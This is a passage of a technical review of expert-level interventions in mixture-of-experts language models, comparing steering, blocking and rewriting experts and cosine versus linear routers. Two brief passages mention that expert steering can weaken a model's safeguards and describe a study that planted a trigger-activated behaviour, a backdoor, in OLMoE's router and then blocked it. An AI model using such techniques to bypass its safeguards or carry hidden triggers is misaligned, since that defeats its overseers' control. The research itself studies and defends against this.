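The measured effect of steering on time words varies between tests: +107% in a comparison with a linear router, +191% in one case, +321% as the median of the 44 prompts, and +567% for a single steer in a test of combined steering. In the +191% case, the probability rose from 0.17 to 0.49, which is an increase of 188%. Rounding could account for the difference.

Relative increases depend heavily on where they start. An expert adds to words' scores, and softmax turns an equal addition to every time word's score into a multiplication of their odds (the probability divided by one minus the probability). Going from 0.17 to 0.49 multiplies the odds by 4.7. The same push produces very different percentages from other starting points:

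| Starting probability | After the push | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | +352% |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | +296% |
| 0.17 | 0.49 | +188% |
| 0.50 | 0.82 | +65% |

So a test on prompts where a time word is already likely will give a smaller percentage increase than a test on neutral ones, even if the expert does the same thing in both. But starting probabilities can't explain the whole range. A push that multiplies the odds by 4.7 can't raise a probability by more than about 370%, however low it starts. The steer that achieved +567% must have multiplied the odds by more, perhaps because the expert's read vector responded more strongly to those prompts. Its starting probability must also have been below 0.15, or the final probability would have exceeded 1.

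The percentage increase also depends on how it is averaged. If steering raises one prompt's probability from 0.01 to 0.05 and another's from 0.40 to 0.60, the average relative increase is 225%, but the average probability rises by only 59%, from 0.205 to 0.325. Without the starting and final probabilities, a reader can't tell whether +567% is a more useful effect than +107%.

### Two steers at once

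When Ternovtsii and Bilak steered towards two categories in the same layer, the temporal effect fell from +567% to +41%. When they steered towards each category in a different layer, the effects were nearly additive. An explanation can be inferred from the routing equations, but the experiment did not measure it.

Within a layer, the weights of the selected experts sum to one, so two targeted experts have to share that weight. Suppose the researchers add both centroids to the position at strength 1, the centroids are perpendicular, and the token starts with a cosine of 0.1 to the time expert and 0.2 to a place expert. The steered position has a cosine of 0.58 with the first and 0.63 with the second. At a temperature of 30, this small gap gives the place expert nearly five times as much weight, leaving the time expert with about 17%. If the token had started equally close to both, each would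 have received half.

The reported numbers are consistent with such a split. If the starting probability was low, the 567% increase corresponds to adding 1.90 to the time words' scores and the 41% increase to adding 0.34, so the time expert would have kept about 18% of its effect on those scores. This estimate ignores the probability that the second category took and assumes that the score rises in proportion to the expert's weight. If the explanation is right, a lower temperature should reduce the interference. At a temperature of 10 instead of 30, the time expert in the example would keep 37% of the weight.

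Steers in different layers don't draw on the same weight. Each target can take nearly all the weight in its own layer, and the residual stream adds their outputs. Their effects on the final probabilities still can't add perfectly, because the probabilities of all words must sum to one. For example, time words and place words might each start at 0.05, and each steer might multiply its category's share by five before softmax rescales the total. The time steer would raise time words to 0.21 alone, but only to 0.18 when combined with the place steer. That loss is far smaller than the loss when both steers are in the same layer.

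Controlling several categories at once therefore requires a suitable expert for each in a different layer. ST-MoE has eight layers, and a category with few good experts may not have one in a layer that isn't already used for another category.

### Blocking an expert

Steering can show that an expert is able to make a category's words more likely. Suppression tests whether the model needs the expert for those words. The researchers bar the expert from selection, the next expert in the ranking takes its place, and the weights still sum to one.

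Blocking a geographic expert lowered the probability of geographic words by 23%. For number words and discourse words, which link one statement to another, blocking an expert had almost no effect. These effects look small beside the steering results partly because a 76% fall is enough to reverse a 321% rise, but 23% is still well short of 76%.

The gap between steering and suppression makes sense if a target expert normally has only a modest share of the weight. If 12 experts shared it equally, each would have about 8%. Suppression removes that 8%, whereas strong steering can raise it to nearly 100%. Other experts may also substitute for a suppressed one. The model has dozens of number experts, for example, and many of them can produce similar words.

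Redundancy is a convenient explanation, though, because it lets researchers keep the label after a failed test. An expert that seldom affects number words in ordinary text would give the same near-zero result. Blocking all the number experts together would help to decide between the two explanations, if the researchers compared the effect with that of blocking an equally large and equally active set of other experts.

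The comparison with a randomly chosen expert is weak for a different reason. With 12 of 1,024 experts active per token, the router selects an average expert for about 1.2% of tokens, and blocking that expert changes nothing for the other 98.8%. If selections were independent, it would have about an 11% chance of being used at least once in a ten-token prompt. Blocking a random expert will therefore appear to do little whether or not its meaning matters, and a larger effect from blocking the targeted expert may show only that blocking an active expert does more than blocking an inactive one.

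A better control would be an expert the router selected for the same token, with a similar weight and output length but an unrelated label. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, ran a test close to this on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Using 64 held-out fill-in-the-blank prompts per concept, they compared removing one naturally selected expert that belonged to the concept with removing a matched expert that didn't. On the 42 religion prompts with controls matched for output length, removing the religion expert lowered the probability of religion words by 0.09 percentage points more than removing the control did. The 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.43 points to a rise of 0.24, so there was no reliable difference.

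This doesn't refute the geographic result. Athmaram and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen3, which has 48 layers of full-sized experts, may compensate more easily than ST-MoE for the loss of one expert. But the geographic result needs the same kind of comparison before anyone can attribute the 23% to geography.

Selectivity also needs a rule, and *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) set one before examining the effects of blocking. It blocked families of 16 experts, such as those for mathematics or Arabic, and called a family modular only if it passed two tests. Blocking the family had to harm performance on its own kind of text by two standard deviations more than the average for random sets of 16, and the harm to any other kind of text could be at most a third as large as the harm to its own. Applied loosely to ST-MoE, the second test would require that blocking the geographic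 expert lower no other category by more than about 8%.

### Rewriting what an expert writes

Rewriting is the most precise of the four interventions. It replaces only the expert's write vector and keeps its centroid and read vector, so the router still selects the expert for the same token, and the token activates it just as strongly. In the two-number example from the description of ST-MoE, an expert with the write vector $(0, 2)$ added $(0,\ 3.52)$ to the stream. Changing the write vector to $(2, 0)$ makes the expert add $(3.52,\ 0)$ for the same token. Ternovtsii and Bilak found that rewriting an expert roughly halved the probability of its target category.

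Rewriting has two advantages over the other tests. Blocking an expert also brings in a substitute and redistributes the weights, and either change could affect the predictions. Rewriting causes neither change, at least in the first pass through the edited layer. It also leaves the expert at the weight the router gave it, unlike a strong steer. If a category then loses half its probability, the expert probably helps predict that category when the model runs normally.

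The new write vector complicates this because it has effects of its own. Suppose time words and place words each have a probability of 0.20 and everything else has 0.60. If the new vector multiplies the weight of place words by six before softmax rescales the total, the probability of time words halves to $0.20/2.00 = 0.10$, even though their score hasn't changed. Two further edits would separate the causes. Setting the write vector to zero would remove the old contribution without adding a new one, and replacing it with random vectors of the same length would show how much harm any edit does.

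If the write vector determines an expert's function, the words that the new vector promotes should rise on the same prompts where the old words fall. This is a stronger prediction than a fall in the old words, because damage alone might easily remove time words but is unlikely to put a chosen category in their place.

### Picking targets by what they write

The steering effect is large, but it is less surprising given that most of the labels came from the experts' write vectors. If an expert is labelled temporal because it writes time words, forcing it on should raise their probability. For an expert in the last layer, the result depends on little besides the label, the expert's response to the token and the final rescaling of the stream. For earlier experts, later layers could have cancelled the effect, so the test could have failed. Its success mainly confirms that the dictionary describes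 the write vectors correctly.

Work on sparse autoencoders supports the same conclusion. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gave each feature an input score, for how well the words it promotes match the text that activates it, and an output score, for how well they match its effect on what the model writes. Features with high output scores steered the model much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept. Ternovtsii and Bilak argue that their experts avoid this mismatch because each one writes its direction straight into the residual stream. This is a fair point about control, but it also means that an expert can be excellent for steering even if we can't infer from this which tokens it normally handles. The activation-steering literature has a similar problem, and *SteerCheck* (2026) separates the evidence that an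 intervention changes the output from the controls needed to attribute the change to a labelled direction.

A less circular method is to pick experts by the tokens they receive and then test their effect on the output. Athmaram and colleagues did this in Qwen3. They identified the expert in each layer that received the most religion tokens, promoted these experts by adding a constant to their router scores, and measured the probability of religion words. The effect was 3.7 times as large as when they promoted experts matched for how often they were selected, and 6.6 times as large as with experts matched for output length. Giving an arbitrary expert a large weight did not reproduce the effect.

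The amount of weight still mattered. In Qwen3, the top expert for a token normally has a weight of about 0.42, and the added constant raised the target's to about 0.96. When Athmaram and colleagues set the religion experts' weight to 0.42, religion words were 3.45 times as likely as in the unmodified model. At 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, the effect vanished. (Rescaling raised the weights the experts actually received to 0.55 and 0.27.)

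In ST-MoE, an equal share of the routing weight among 12 experts is only 0.083, but under the steering formula a push of strength 1 can give the target expert almost all of it. The median of +321% may therefore reflect what the temporal expert does when it receives nearly all of a layer's weight. A strong steer also leaves little weight for the experts that the token would otherwise have used, which could change the probability of time words even if the target expert contributed nothing. To measure the temporal expert's ordinary contribution, researchers would have to steer just hard enough to give it a typical weight, then give an unrelated expert the same weight on the same prompts.

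## Cosine and linear routers trained side by side

Geometric routing might make experts more specialised or easier to control, or it might only make their specialisation easier to see. The interventions on ST-MoE can't distinguish these possibilities, because they all used models with cosine routers. Researchers need to compare pairs of models that are as similar as possible except for their routers.

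### SRA with both routers

The first version of the SRA study, *Opening the Black Box* (Ternovtsii, 2025), made the strongest claim for geometry. It reported that cosine-routed experts formed coherent groups while linear-routed ones were "noisy", based on a list of six experts from one model and four from the other. The cosine model also had slightly better perplexity (13.41 against 13.53) and fewer dead experts (5 of 512 against 76). However, the router may not have been the only difference, because the cosine model's training included a loss that pushed the anchors apart, and removing this loss did considerable harm in a shorter run.

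Ternovtsii and Bilak later ran a fairer comparison. They trained models of about 295 million parameters with each router, using the same bandpass loss and two schedules. One schedule started with one selected expert per token and the other with two, and both moved to four. They ran each combination of router and schedule with three seeds, for 12 runs in total.

| Router and schedule | Validation perplexity | Test perplexity (one seed) | Internal Cohesion | External Purity | Vocabulary entropy (one seed) |
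|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 1 then 4 | 12.45 ± 0.03 | 13.01 | 0.250 | 0.361 | 0.366 |
| Cosine, 1 then 4 | 12.57 ± 0.03 | 12.96 | 0.232 | 0.362 | 0.330 |
| Linear, 2 then 4 | 12.57 ± 0.02 | 13.18 | 0.240 | 0.325 | 0.416 |
| Cosine, 2 then 4 | 12.52 ± 0.02 | 12.89 | 0.219 | 0.326 | 0.384 |

Neither router consistently gave better perplexity. On the first schedule, the linear router had lower perplexity with all three seeds (paired t-test, $p = 0.050$). The cosine router had lower perplexity on the second schedule, and on both schedules in a single-seed evaluation on the test text.

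They conclude that "the training recipe—not the routing mechanism—drives semantic specialization". The strongest evidence is External Purity, which changed by 0.001 with the router and by about 0.036 with the schedule. The recipe also affected perplexity more than the router did. A new balancing loss and schedule lowered the linear model's perplexity from 12.76 to 12.45, more than twice the largest gap between routers.

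The other two measures fit the conclusion less well. Internal Cohesion changed more with the router (0.018–0.021, in favour of the linear one) than with the schedule (0.010–0.013), but this is weak evidence because Internal Cohesion matched the language-model judges' scores poorly. Vocabulary entropy matched them better, and the router affected it about two-thirds as much as the schedule did. Cosine-routed experts received a narrower set of tokens on both schedules, although these figures come from one seed.

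The judges' scores also leaned slightly towards the cosine router.

| Judge | Cosine | Linear |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.32 | 7.20 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 6.86 | 6.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.95 | 5.76 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. A randomly chosen cosine-routed expert outscored a linear-routed one only 3 to 4 percentage points more often than the reverse. The agreement between judges adds little evidence, since all three scored the same lists from one pair of models. When they scored samples from the other two seeds, using longer lists of tokens, the difference ranged from −0.38 to +0.25.

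A final test used 100 words, such as technical terms, that the tokenizer splits into two to five pieces. Ternovtsii and Bilak put each word in ten sentences and measured how often its pieces shared a top-ranked expert. The average was 0.453 for the cosine router and 0.443 for the linear one. The cosine router scored slightly lower than the linear one in the first layer, and its lead was largest in the last layer (0.469 against 0.443).

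They report $p < 0.001$ for the last two layers. Six models divide into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so shuffling whole models between the groups can't give a $p$-value below 0.05. The test must have shuffled something smaller, such as words or sentences, so it shows a difference between these particular models, not between router types in general. Another three pairs of models might not show the same difference.

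The SRA runs are consistent with a small effect of geometry on specialisation, mainly through narrower vocabularies. They don't support the original contrast between coherent and noisy experts.

### Five cosine designs and an equivalence test

In their study of ST-MoE, Ternovtsii and Bilak asked whether how tokens are matched with experts affects perplexity. They trained five cosine-routed designs with three seeds each. Three were Wide, Deep and the version of Deep whose number of passes varies by layer. They used the other two to test why Deep's repeated passes had brought no benefit.

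One of these was Wide with a learned number that multiplied the experts' combined output. If Deep's passes mainly amplify one update, a single multiplier should have the same effect, and this design averaged a perplexity of 34.10. The other gave each of Deep's passes its own projection. This reduced the cosine similarity between the first two updates from 0.805 to 0.049, so the passes no longer repeated each other, but the average perplexity was still 34.05. The averages for all five designs ranged from 34.05 to 34.65.

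To claim that designs perform equally well, it isn't enough to find no significant difference, since a small experiment could miss a real one. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher chooses a margin $\delta$, the largest difference to be treated as unimportant, and calculates a 90% confidence interval from $L$ to $U$ for the difference in loss. The designs count as equivalent if the whole interval lies within the margin:

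$$-\delta \le L \le U \le \delta.$$

Ternovtsii and Bilak set $\delta$ at 0.03. A loss difference of 0.03 multiplies perplexity by $e^{0.03}$, or about 1.03, which adds roughly one point at a perplexity of 34. All ten pairs of cosine designs passed at this margin, but only five passed at a stricter margin of 0.02.

The linear router's lead over Wide was 0.033 (interval 0.025 to 0.041), almost the same as the margin. Wide and Deep differed by 0.023, and the interval, 0.017 to 0.030, only just fits within the margin. The two intervals overlap, yet the first comparison counts as a clear difference and the second as equivalence. The paper justifies the margin partly by citing the linear router's lead. It also reports results for a margin of 0.05, under which the linear router would have counted as equivalent to Wide.

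The intervals come from resampling 50 batches of validation text, so they also leave out variation between training runs. The cosine designs' averages over three seeds are better evidence, and they differ by at most 0.60 points. The linear router's perplexity of 32.76 is 1.17 points below the best of the 15 cosine runs. The cosine designs therefore perform similarly, and the linear router probably does better, though it had only one run.

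### Where the linear router's lead comes from

| Router | Reported routing parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 8.39 million | 32.76 |
| Cosine, 341 dimensions | 8.38 million | 33.14 |
| Cosine, 64 dimensions (Wide, best of three runs) | 1.57 million | 33.93 |
| None, dense layer with 12 neurons | – | 34.49 |
| Cosine, frozen random centroids | 1.05 million, frozen | 35.03 |
| Hash | 0 | 36.04 |
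| None, dense layer with 1,120 neurons | – | 29.36 |

The linear router had more than five times as many routing parameters as Wide, so its lower perplexity could be due to the extra parameters. When Ternovtsii and Bilak widened the cosine router's space from 64 to 341 dimensions to match the parameter count, its perplexity fell to 33.14, closing about two-thirds of the gap. They conclude that routing capacity matters more than the choice between cosine and linear scores.

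A wider space helps because it allows more varied patterns of scores. With 64 dimensions, the router has only 64 independent directions for 1,024 experts, so it can't adjust each expert's score separately. The result also weakens the earlier argument for the bottleneck, which came from a smaller, briefly trained model that did worse with a wider space.

The parameter match appears to be incomplete. The projections and centroids for 341 dimensions total 5.59 million parameters over eight layers, and the rest of the reported 8.38 million appears to be the same unused vectors that inflated the count for 64 dimensions. A true match would take 512 dimensions and might close more of the gap. The remaining gap of 0.38 points is smaller than the spread between Wide's three runs (33.93 to 34.37).

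The dense model with 12 neurons does the same amount of expert computation per token as Wide but has no router. It reached a perplexity of 34.49. Wide averaged 34.22, so choosing among 1,024 experts improved perplexity by only 0.27 points on average, while the linear router improved it by 1.73. A difference of about 1 point between routers is therefore large compared with what routing contributed in these models, though small relative to the total perplexity.

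### Frozen and hashed routers

Ternovtsii and Bilak also trained a model whose centroids stayed at their random starting positions, and another that assigned tokens to experts by a fixed, "position-based" hash rule. Their perplexities were 35.03 and 36.04, each from one run. They describe this as graceful degradation and infer that experts learn useful representations even without learned routing. But both models did worse than the small dense model, which has no router and reached 34.49.

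In other models, a frozen router has performed nearly as well as a learned one. Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli (2026), in *Self-Routing*, trained versions of a GPT-2-sized model with eight experts per layer, two selected for each token. On WikiText, perplexity was 26.7 with a learned router and 27.0 with a frozen random one. When the router drew new random scores at every step, perplexity was 34.6, slightly worse than a dense model's 33.6. *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* (2024) found the same pattern on OpenWebText. In one setting, the learned router scored 22.63, the frozen one 22.69, and one randomised at every step 26.88.

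A frozen router can work because the rest of the model adapts to it. Suppose a frozen router sends every vector near $(1, 0)$ to expert 1. Earlier layers can learn to produce vectors near $(1, 0)$ for tokens that would benefit from expert 1. The model still learns where to send each token, but it does so by changing the tokens' vectors instead of the router. If the router changes at every step, the earlier layers have nothing stable to adapt to.

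Mohamud and colleagues went further and removed the router. They used eight of the numbers in each token's vector as the scores for the eight experts, which gave a perplexity of 27.4. Training had moved the routing information into the eight numbers used to select experts, which separated tokens by expert more clearly than other numbers in the same vectors did.

A centroid's position can become informative without being learned, because tokens can organise around a random centroid. This also means we can't attribute any order found in routing space to geometry alone.

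### What single-neuron experts cost

The dense model with 1,120 neurons had exactly as many parameters as Wide, but it reached a perplexity of 29.36, compared with Wide's 33.93, and trained in about half the time. Ternovtsii and Bilak attribute the gap to rank-1 experts being less efficient at this scale, which they present as a trade-off for units that people can decode individually.

The dense model differs from Wide in more than structure, because it also runs all 1,120 neurons for every token, about 93 times as many as Wide. Some of the 4.6-point gap must therefore come from Wide using so few neurons. Giving each expert two neurons did not narrow the gap and left perplexity at 34.92.

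Models without rank-1 experts can also have decodable neurons. Each neuron in an ordinary feed-forward layer has one read vector and one write vector, so a researcher could make a Semantic Dictionary for the dense model too. The sparse model adds a short list of the neurons that acted on a given token, and researchers can change that list.

### Steering with a linear router

Ternovtsii and Bilak tested whether experts can also be steered under a linear router, using the model with a perplexity of 32.76. They ran prompts from a category through the model to find experts active on that category, then added a constant to the chosen expert's score. The probability of geographic words rose by 293%. They compare this with a 107% rise for the cosine router, but that figure is for words about time.

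The same paper reports much smaller effects for geographic words in the cosine model. Steering raised the probability of those words by 41% on prompts chosen to suit the category, and by a median of 56% over 39 varied prompts. The difference favours the linear router, but the experts also differed, as perhaps did the prompts and starting probabilities, and a constant added to a score has no obvious equivalent in the strength of a push towards a centroid. The paper reports that three of its tests were repeated on the linear model, but gives percentages only for steering. The experiment shows that linear-routed experts can be steered, but not which router gives better control.

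They call linear steering "effective but opaque" because it changes one score by a constant instead of moving a token through a space. The difference is in the steering method, and either method works with either router. A researcher could add a constant to one expert's cosine score, much as the suppression test lowered such a score to minus infinity. With a linear router, adding a multiple of an expert's router vector to the router's input would move a token towards that expert. Using the same method on both models, and adjusting its strength until each target expert had the same weight, would make the comparison much fairer.

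### Is only cosine routing transparent?

The remaining advantage claimed for geometric routing is transparency. According to Ternovtsii and Bilak, finding the right experts under a linear router means running prompts for each category, whereas "cosine routing lets you read them from the centroid matrix". They didn't test this against a linear router, so the argument that follows is an inference from the equations and from how they chose their experts, not a published finding.

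They found most of their steering targets without using the centroid matrix. For six of the ten categories, they searched the experts' write vectors for suitable words. Two more came from the automatic clustering, which grouped experts by their decoded words rather than their positions in routing space. For the knockouts, they ran prompts and checked which experts the router selected. Write vectors don't depend on the router's formula, so the same search would work on single-neuron experts under a linear router.

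Researchers can also inspect a linear router's vectors. In a model of ST-MoE's width, each has 1,024 numbers, the same as a token's vector, so the two can be compared directly. A centroid has 64 numbers and can be compared with a token's vector only through the projection, so the linear router's vector is, if anything, one step closer to the vocabulary.

With either router, a position is hard to interpret without tokens to compare it to. Beyond the first layer, a token's vector depends on its context, so finding its true position requires running text through the model. The fixed embeddings of vocabulary items can serve as rough substitutes. The best evidence that this can work comes from SRA, where Ternovtsii and Bilak ranked tokens by their similarity to anchors and obtained clear lists, including one of words for storms. But these are selected examples, and there are no matching lists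 for the linear router's vectors. The judges' census can't make up for either limitation, because its lists came from recorded routing.

Being able to inspect a vector also doesn't mean it has a simple name. In two large models with linear routers, *RouterInterp* found that keeping fewer sparse-autoencoder features active per token generally made predictions of routing worse. This suggests that the routers respond to many features together. A centroid that combined as many features would be just as hard to label, even if the formula for its score were simple.

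Cosine routing is still more convenient to interpret, because a map of angles always gives the right order of experts. Under a linear router, the vectors' lengths can change that order, so a researcher also needs the length of each expert's vector to correct the map. Cosine scores also have the same range for every expert and layer, which makes them easier to compare. The advantage is only one of convenience, since both routers expose everything needed to calculate their choices.

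SRA's routing weights were also more consistently even across layers. Ternovtsii and Bilak measured how evenly each layer spread its probabilities over the 256 experts, on a scale where 1 is perfectly even. With one seed and the schedule that began with one expert, the cosine layers scored between 0.82 and 0.93 and the linear layers between 0.47 and 0.93. The lowest score, 0.47, is equivalent to an even spread over about 14 experts, although they describe that layer as nearly deterministic. The cosine router's limited range and its temperature make extreme weights less likely. This may help someone comparing layers, but more even weights don't make an expert's function any easier to name.

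## Interventions on experts in larger models

Ternovtsii and Bilak's interventions had some success in ST-MoE, which has under 100 million parameters and single-neuron experts. A larger model has more layers that can compensate for a change, and each of its experts does more, so the same interventions might fail there. Nearly all MoE models with a billion or more parameters have linear routers. Experiments on them can show whether intervening on experts has predictable effects, but not whether cosine routing would make the effects more predictable.

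### Switching off thousands of experts

When a layer has few experts, each one has to handle many kinds of input. One remedy is to use far more experts and build them from shared parts. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) did this mainly for image models. Its layers have no top-k selection. Each expert $n$ is a matrix $W_n$, and the layer computes

$$y = \sum_{n=1}^{N} a_n W_n z,$$

where $z$ is the input and many of the weights $a_n$ are zero. Storing 256 separate matrices of 512 × 512 numbers would take 67 million parameters. Building them from 512 shared factors takes about 655,000.

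With 32 experts, some processed unrelated images; one processed images of alligators, limousines and a quilt. With 256, many experts specialised in one category or visual theme. The paper also reduced demographic bias in a classifier of face photographs by editing the contribution of particular combinations of experts. Its language models had only about 100 million parameters, and its evidence of specialisation in them was qualitative.

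Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, applied a similar idea to language models with 850 million to 4.1 billion parameters. Each layer of their model, MONET, has 262,144 experts but stores only 512 first halves and 512 second halves. In one of its two designs, expert $(i, j)$ joins first half $i$ to second half $j$:

$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\,\sigma(U_i x + b_i) + c_j,$$

where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. The router scores the two halves separately, using dot products, and multiplies their weights to get the expert's weight. Switching off an expert therefore blocks one pairing and deletes no stored parameters, because 511 other experts use each half.

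To test whether MONET's experts hold separate knowledge, Park and colleagues sorted MMLU questions into 14 domains. They assigned an expert to a domain if its routing probability there was at least twice as high as in any other domain. They then switched off all the experts for one domain (about 36,000 on average, or 2% of the total) and retested the model on all 14. They ran similar tests on three other models. The averages below, in percentage points, are calculated from their results.

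| Model | What they switched off | Change in target domain | Change in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONET, 1.4 billion parameters | The domain's experts | −2.7 | −0.2 |
| OLMoE | The domain's most active expert | −4.9 | −2.2 |
| Dense model, 1.3 billion parameters | The domain's neurons | −2.2 | −1.1 |
| Gemma 2 with sparse autoencoders | The domain's features | −4.2 | −4.0 |

MONET's losses were the most selective. Park and colleagues didn't compare them with the losses from removing random experts, but removing another domain's experts provides a rough control. Chemistry scores fell by 5.5 points without the chemistry experts and by 0.7 points on average without another domain's experts. The separation wasn't complete, since removing the chemistry experts also lowered biology scores by 2.4 points.

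However, the model kept most of its knowledge. MONET originally answered only about 34–35% of MMLU questions correctly, and guessing would give 25%, so an average loss of 2.7 points removes between a quarter and a third of its advantage over guessing. Accuracy on law fell by only 0.8 points, although law's group of experts (47,000) was larger than chemistry's (30,000).

The comparison with OLMoE uses a different selection rule as well as a different model. None of OLMoE's experts met the twofold rule, so Park and colleagues removed whichever expert was most often the most active in a domain. Such an expert may be highly active in every domain.

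Effects were much larger for programming languages. In a version of MONET trained on code, Park and colleagues measured the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts. Removing the Python experts lowered this share by 30.6 percentage points in Python and by an average of 1.1 points in five other languages. Removing the experts for each of the other languages lowered it by between 9.1 points (JavaScript) and 26.6 points (PHP) in the target language, and by an average of 0.6 to 1.8 points in the rest. This is strong evidence of selective control, but programming languages differ in vocabulary and grammar, so the experts may not be specialised by meaning.

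Park and colleagues also removed experts whose routing scores correlated with toxic text. Controlling toxic output this way required removing a large share of the model's experts. Removing 4.1% of them lowered the probability of toxic output after toxic prompts from 0.93 to 0.77 without changing average performance on other tests. Removing 14.4% lowered the probability to 0.56 but slightly reduced performance. On a second toxicity test, removing 1.4% of the experts had no effect.

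### Experts chosen by behaviour

MONET's design makes experts numerous from the start of training. SteerMoE, the method that Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, introduced, works on existing models without retraining them. It has three steps:

1. Run pairs of inputs that show opposite behaviours.
2. Compare how often the router selects each expert in the two cases.
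3. While the model generates text, switch on experts associated with the wanted behaviour or switch off those associated with its opposite.

For example, an expert that the router selects for 30% of tokens in one case and 10% in the other is a candidate for the third step. Fayyaz and colleagues tested six models on 11 benchmarks and report that steering improved faithfulness, meaning how closely answers keep to a supplied document, by 27% in the best case. They also found that steering can weaken a model's safeguards.

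The first two steps produce only a correlation. An expert might be more active in faithful answers because those answers contain more quotations. The third step tests whether the selected experts affect the behaviour. But even a successful intervention doesn't show that any one expert represents faithfulness, which isn't a concept like time or geography.

Activating an expert that the router hadn't chosen displaces one that it had, because the model still selects a fixed number of experts. *Routes of Reasoning* (2026) activated and deactivated experts in four models of 26 to 120 billion parameters. The largest, gpt-oss-120b, selects four experts per layer, so forcing one in replaces a quarter of the original selection. A change in behaviour could come from either the new expert or the loss of the old one.

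A single expert can have a large effect on a behaviour even in a model with billions of parameters, at least when training has given it that role. In *Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, researchers trained only OLMoE's router until a trigger in the input produced a target behaviour. They then blocked, in every layer, the expert that inputs with the trigger used disproportionately. Across eight seeds, the rate of the behaviour fell from about 99.8% to 23%, while matched placebo blocks had little effect. Most of the drop came from blocking one expert in layer 2. The controls are good, but the researchers planted this behaviour through the router, and behaviours that a model learns in ordinary training may be less concentrated.

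### Forcing a path through the network

Athmaram and colleagues came closest to repeating the ST-MoE steering experiments in a large model. Their main tests forced one expert in each of 16 middle layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. They built a religion path from Chinese words and measured its effect on English words, so that a positive result couldn't come merely from repeating the tokens used to find the path.

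On 60 neutral prompts, the path made English religion words 7.1 times as likely as a path of random experts did. On a separate word list, the ratio was 12.4. This supports a semantic account better than most routing evidence does, because words in the two languages share no tokens. The religion words were still unlikely, with a total probability of 0.83%, compared with 0.12% under the random path.

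Such a shift in probability may not show up in the generated text. A money path made money words 3.6 times as likely as the random path did, but they still made up only about 1% of the generated words, no more than with random experts. The format of the text was much easier to change. Athmaram and colleagues took a path from colons in clock times and applied it to colons in Python code. The share of digits in the output rose from 9% to 79%, compared with 2% for a random path. Many of the outputs were long strings of digits rather than times, so even this control was crude.

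They suggest that formats persist by reinforcing themselves. Once a model has written a digit, another digit becomes more likely. Steering only the first generated token raised the share of digits to 21%, and steering the first four raised it to 60%. They hypothesise that concept words don't reinforce themselves in this way.

The method also worked for only some concepts. Of the nine tested, religion and money responded strongly and law weakly. Medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time didn't respond reliably, though time had steered best in ST-MoE. Forcing the path labelled "nature" multiplied the odds of religion words by about five relative to a random path and lowered the odds of nature words by a third.

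Results also varied between models. The religion path had 3.2 times the effect of a path of random experts in Qwen1.5-MoE, 1.3 times in OLMoE, and 0.2 times in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

Part of this variation may come from how models weight their experts. OLMoE doesn't rescale the selected weights to sum to one, so adding the usual constant to a target's score raised the total weight of the selected experts from about 0.4 to 0.98. The clock-time path had no effect under these conditions. When the total was held at its normal level, the path raised the share of digits from 4% to 28%, though only four of 40 outputs began with a valid time.

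### Whether routing statistics identify important experts

Before acting on an expert, researchers need to choose one, and routing statistics are the cheapest guide. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested whether four such statistics predict how much the model needs an expert. The statistics were how often the router selects the expert, its average weight when selected, and the average size and variability of its activation. They used OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with five layers in each. For every statistic and layer, they followed the same steps:

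1. Sample 200 token positions.
2. At each position, rank the selected experts by the statistic.
3. Remove the top-ranked expert and measure how much the loss on the next token rises. Restore it, then do the same for the bottom-ranked expert.
4. Test whether the first rise is reliably larger than the second.

They report the difference as Cohen's $d$, the average difference divided by its standard deviation. If the two rises differ by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2, $d$ is 0.1. In all 60 combinations of statistic, layer and model, $d$ stayed below 0.23, and no result passed both significance tests.

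As a control, Engmann and colleagues ranked experts by their weight on the token in question instead of an average over many tokens. One of 15 results passed, in OLMoE's last layer, with a $d$ of 0.231. They argue that this rules out a lack of statistical power, but one of the rejected results, for the variability of activation in Qwen's last layer, had almost the same confidence interval (0.08 to 0.36, compared with 0.09 to 0.37 for the control). It failed on the second test. With 200 tokens and their strict threshold, the first test alone would detect a true effect of 0.2 only about 40% of the time. The audit shows that these statistics are poor guides to importance, though they may still contain some information.

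That finding is compatible with strong specialisation. An expert for legal text would be used rarely overall but still matter a great deal on legal tokens, and averages over a whole corpus would miss this. The audit is therefore evidence against choosing experts by how often they are used, but not against choosing them by what they do.

Another experiment is harder to reconcile with simple control. Engmann and colleagues removed up to seven of the eight selected experts from one OLMoE layer at a time. In the five layers they tested between the first and the tenth, average loss rose by less than 0.083, a perplexity increase of under 9%. In the last layer, removing two experts raised the loss by 0.155, and removing seven raised it by 0.431, a perplexity increase of 54%.

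In ST-MoE, by contrast, Ternovtsii and Bilak found that knocking out a single expert had its largest average effect in the first layer. However, they measured the effect with KL divergence, which is never negative, whereas the OLMoE result is an average change in loss, where rises and falls on different tokens can cancel out. A small average change in OLMoE could therefore hide large changes on individual tokens.

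Engmann and colleagues conclude that methods for pruning experts succeed because early layers are so redundant that almost any choice of experts to remove looks harmless. Their experiment makes this plausible, but it removed experts from only one layer at a time. Pruning removes them from many layers at once, and a model that tolerates each loss separately might not tolerate all of them together.

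### One expert or the whole route

If the expert with the most weight accounts for nearly all of the output, controlling it might be enough. According to *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (2026), the 2025 workshop paper MoE Lens found that this expert's output closely approximates that of the full set of experts.

Some of that resemblance would arise from the weights alone. Suppose the top expert has a weight of 0.42, which is typical in Qwen3, and seven others share the rest equally. If all eight outputs had the same length and were perpendicular to one another, the top expert's output would still have a cosine of 0.89 with the weighted sum. Close agreement in direction therefore doesn't mean that the other experts duplicate the top one, or that the model could do without them.

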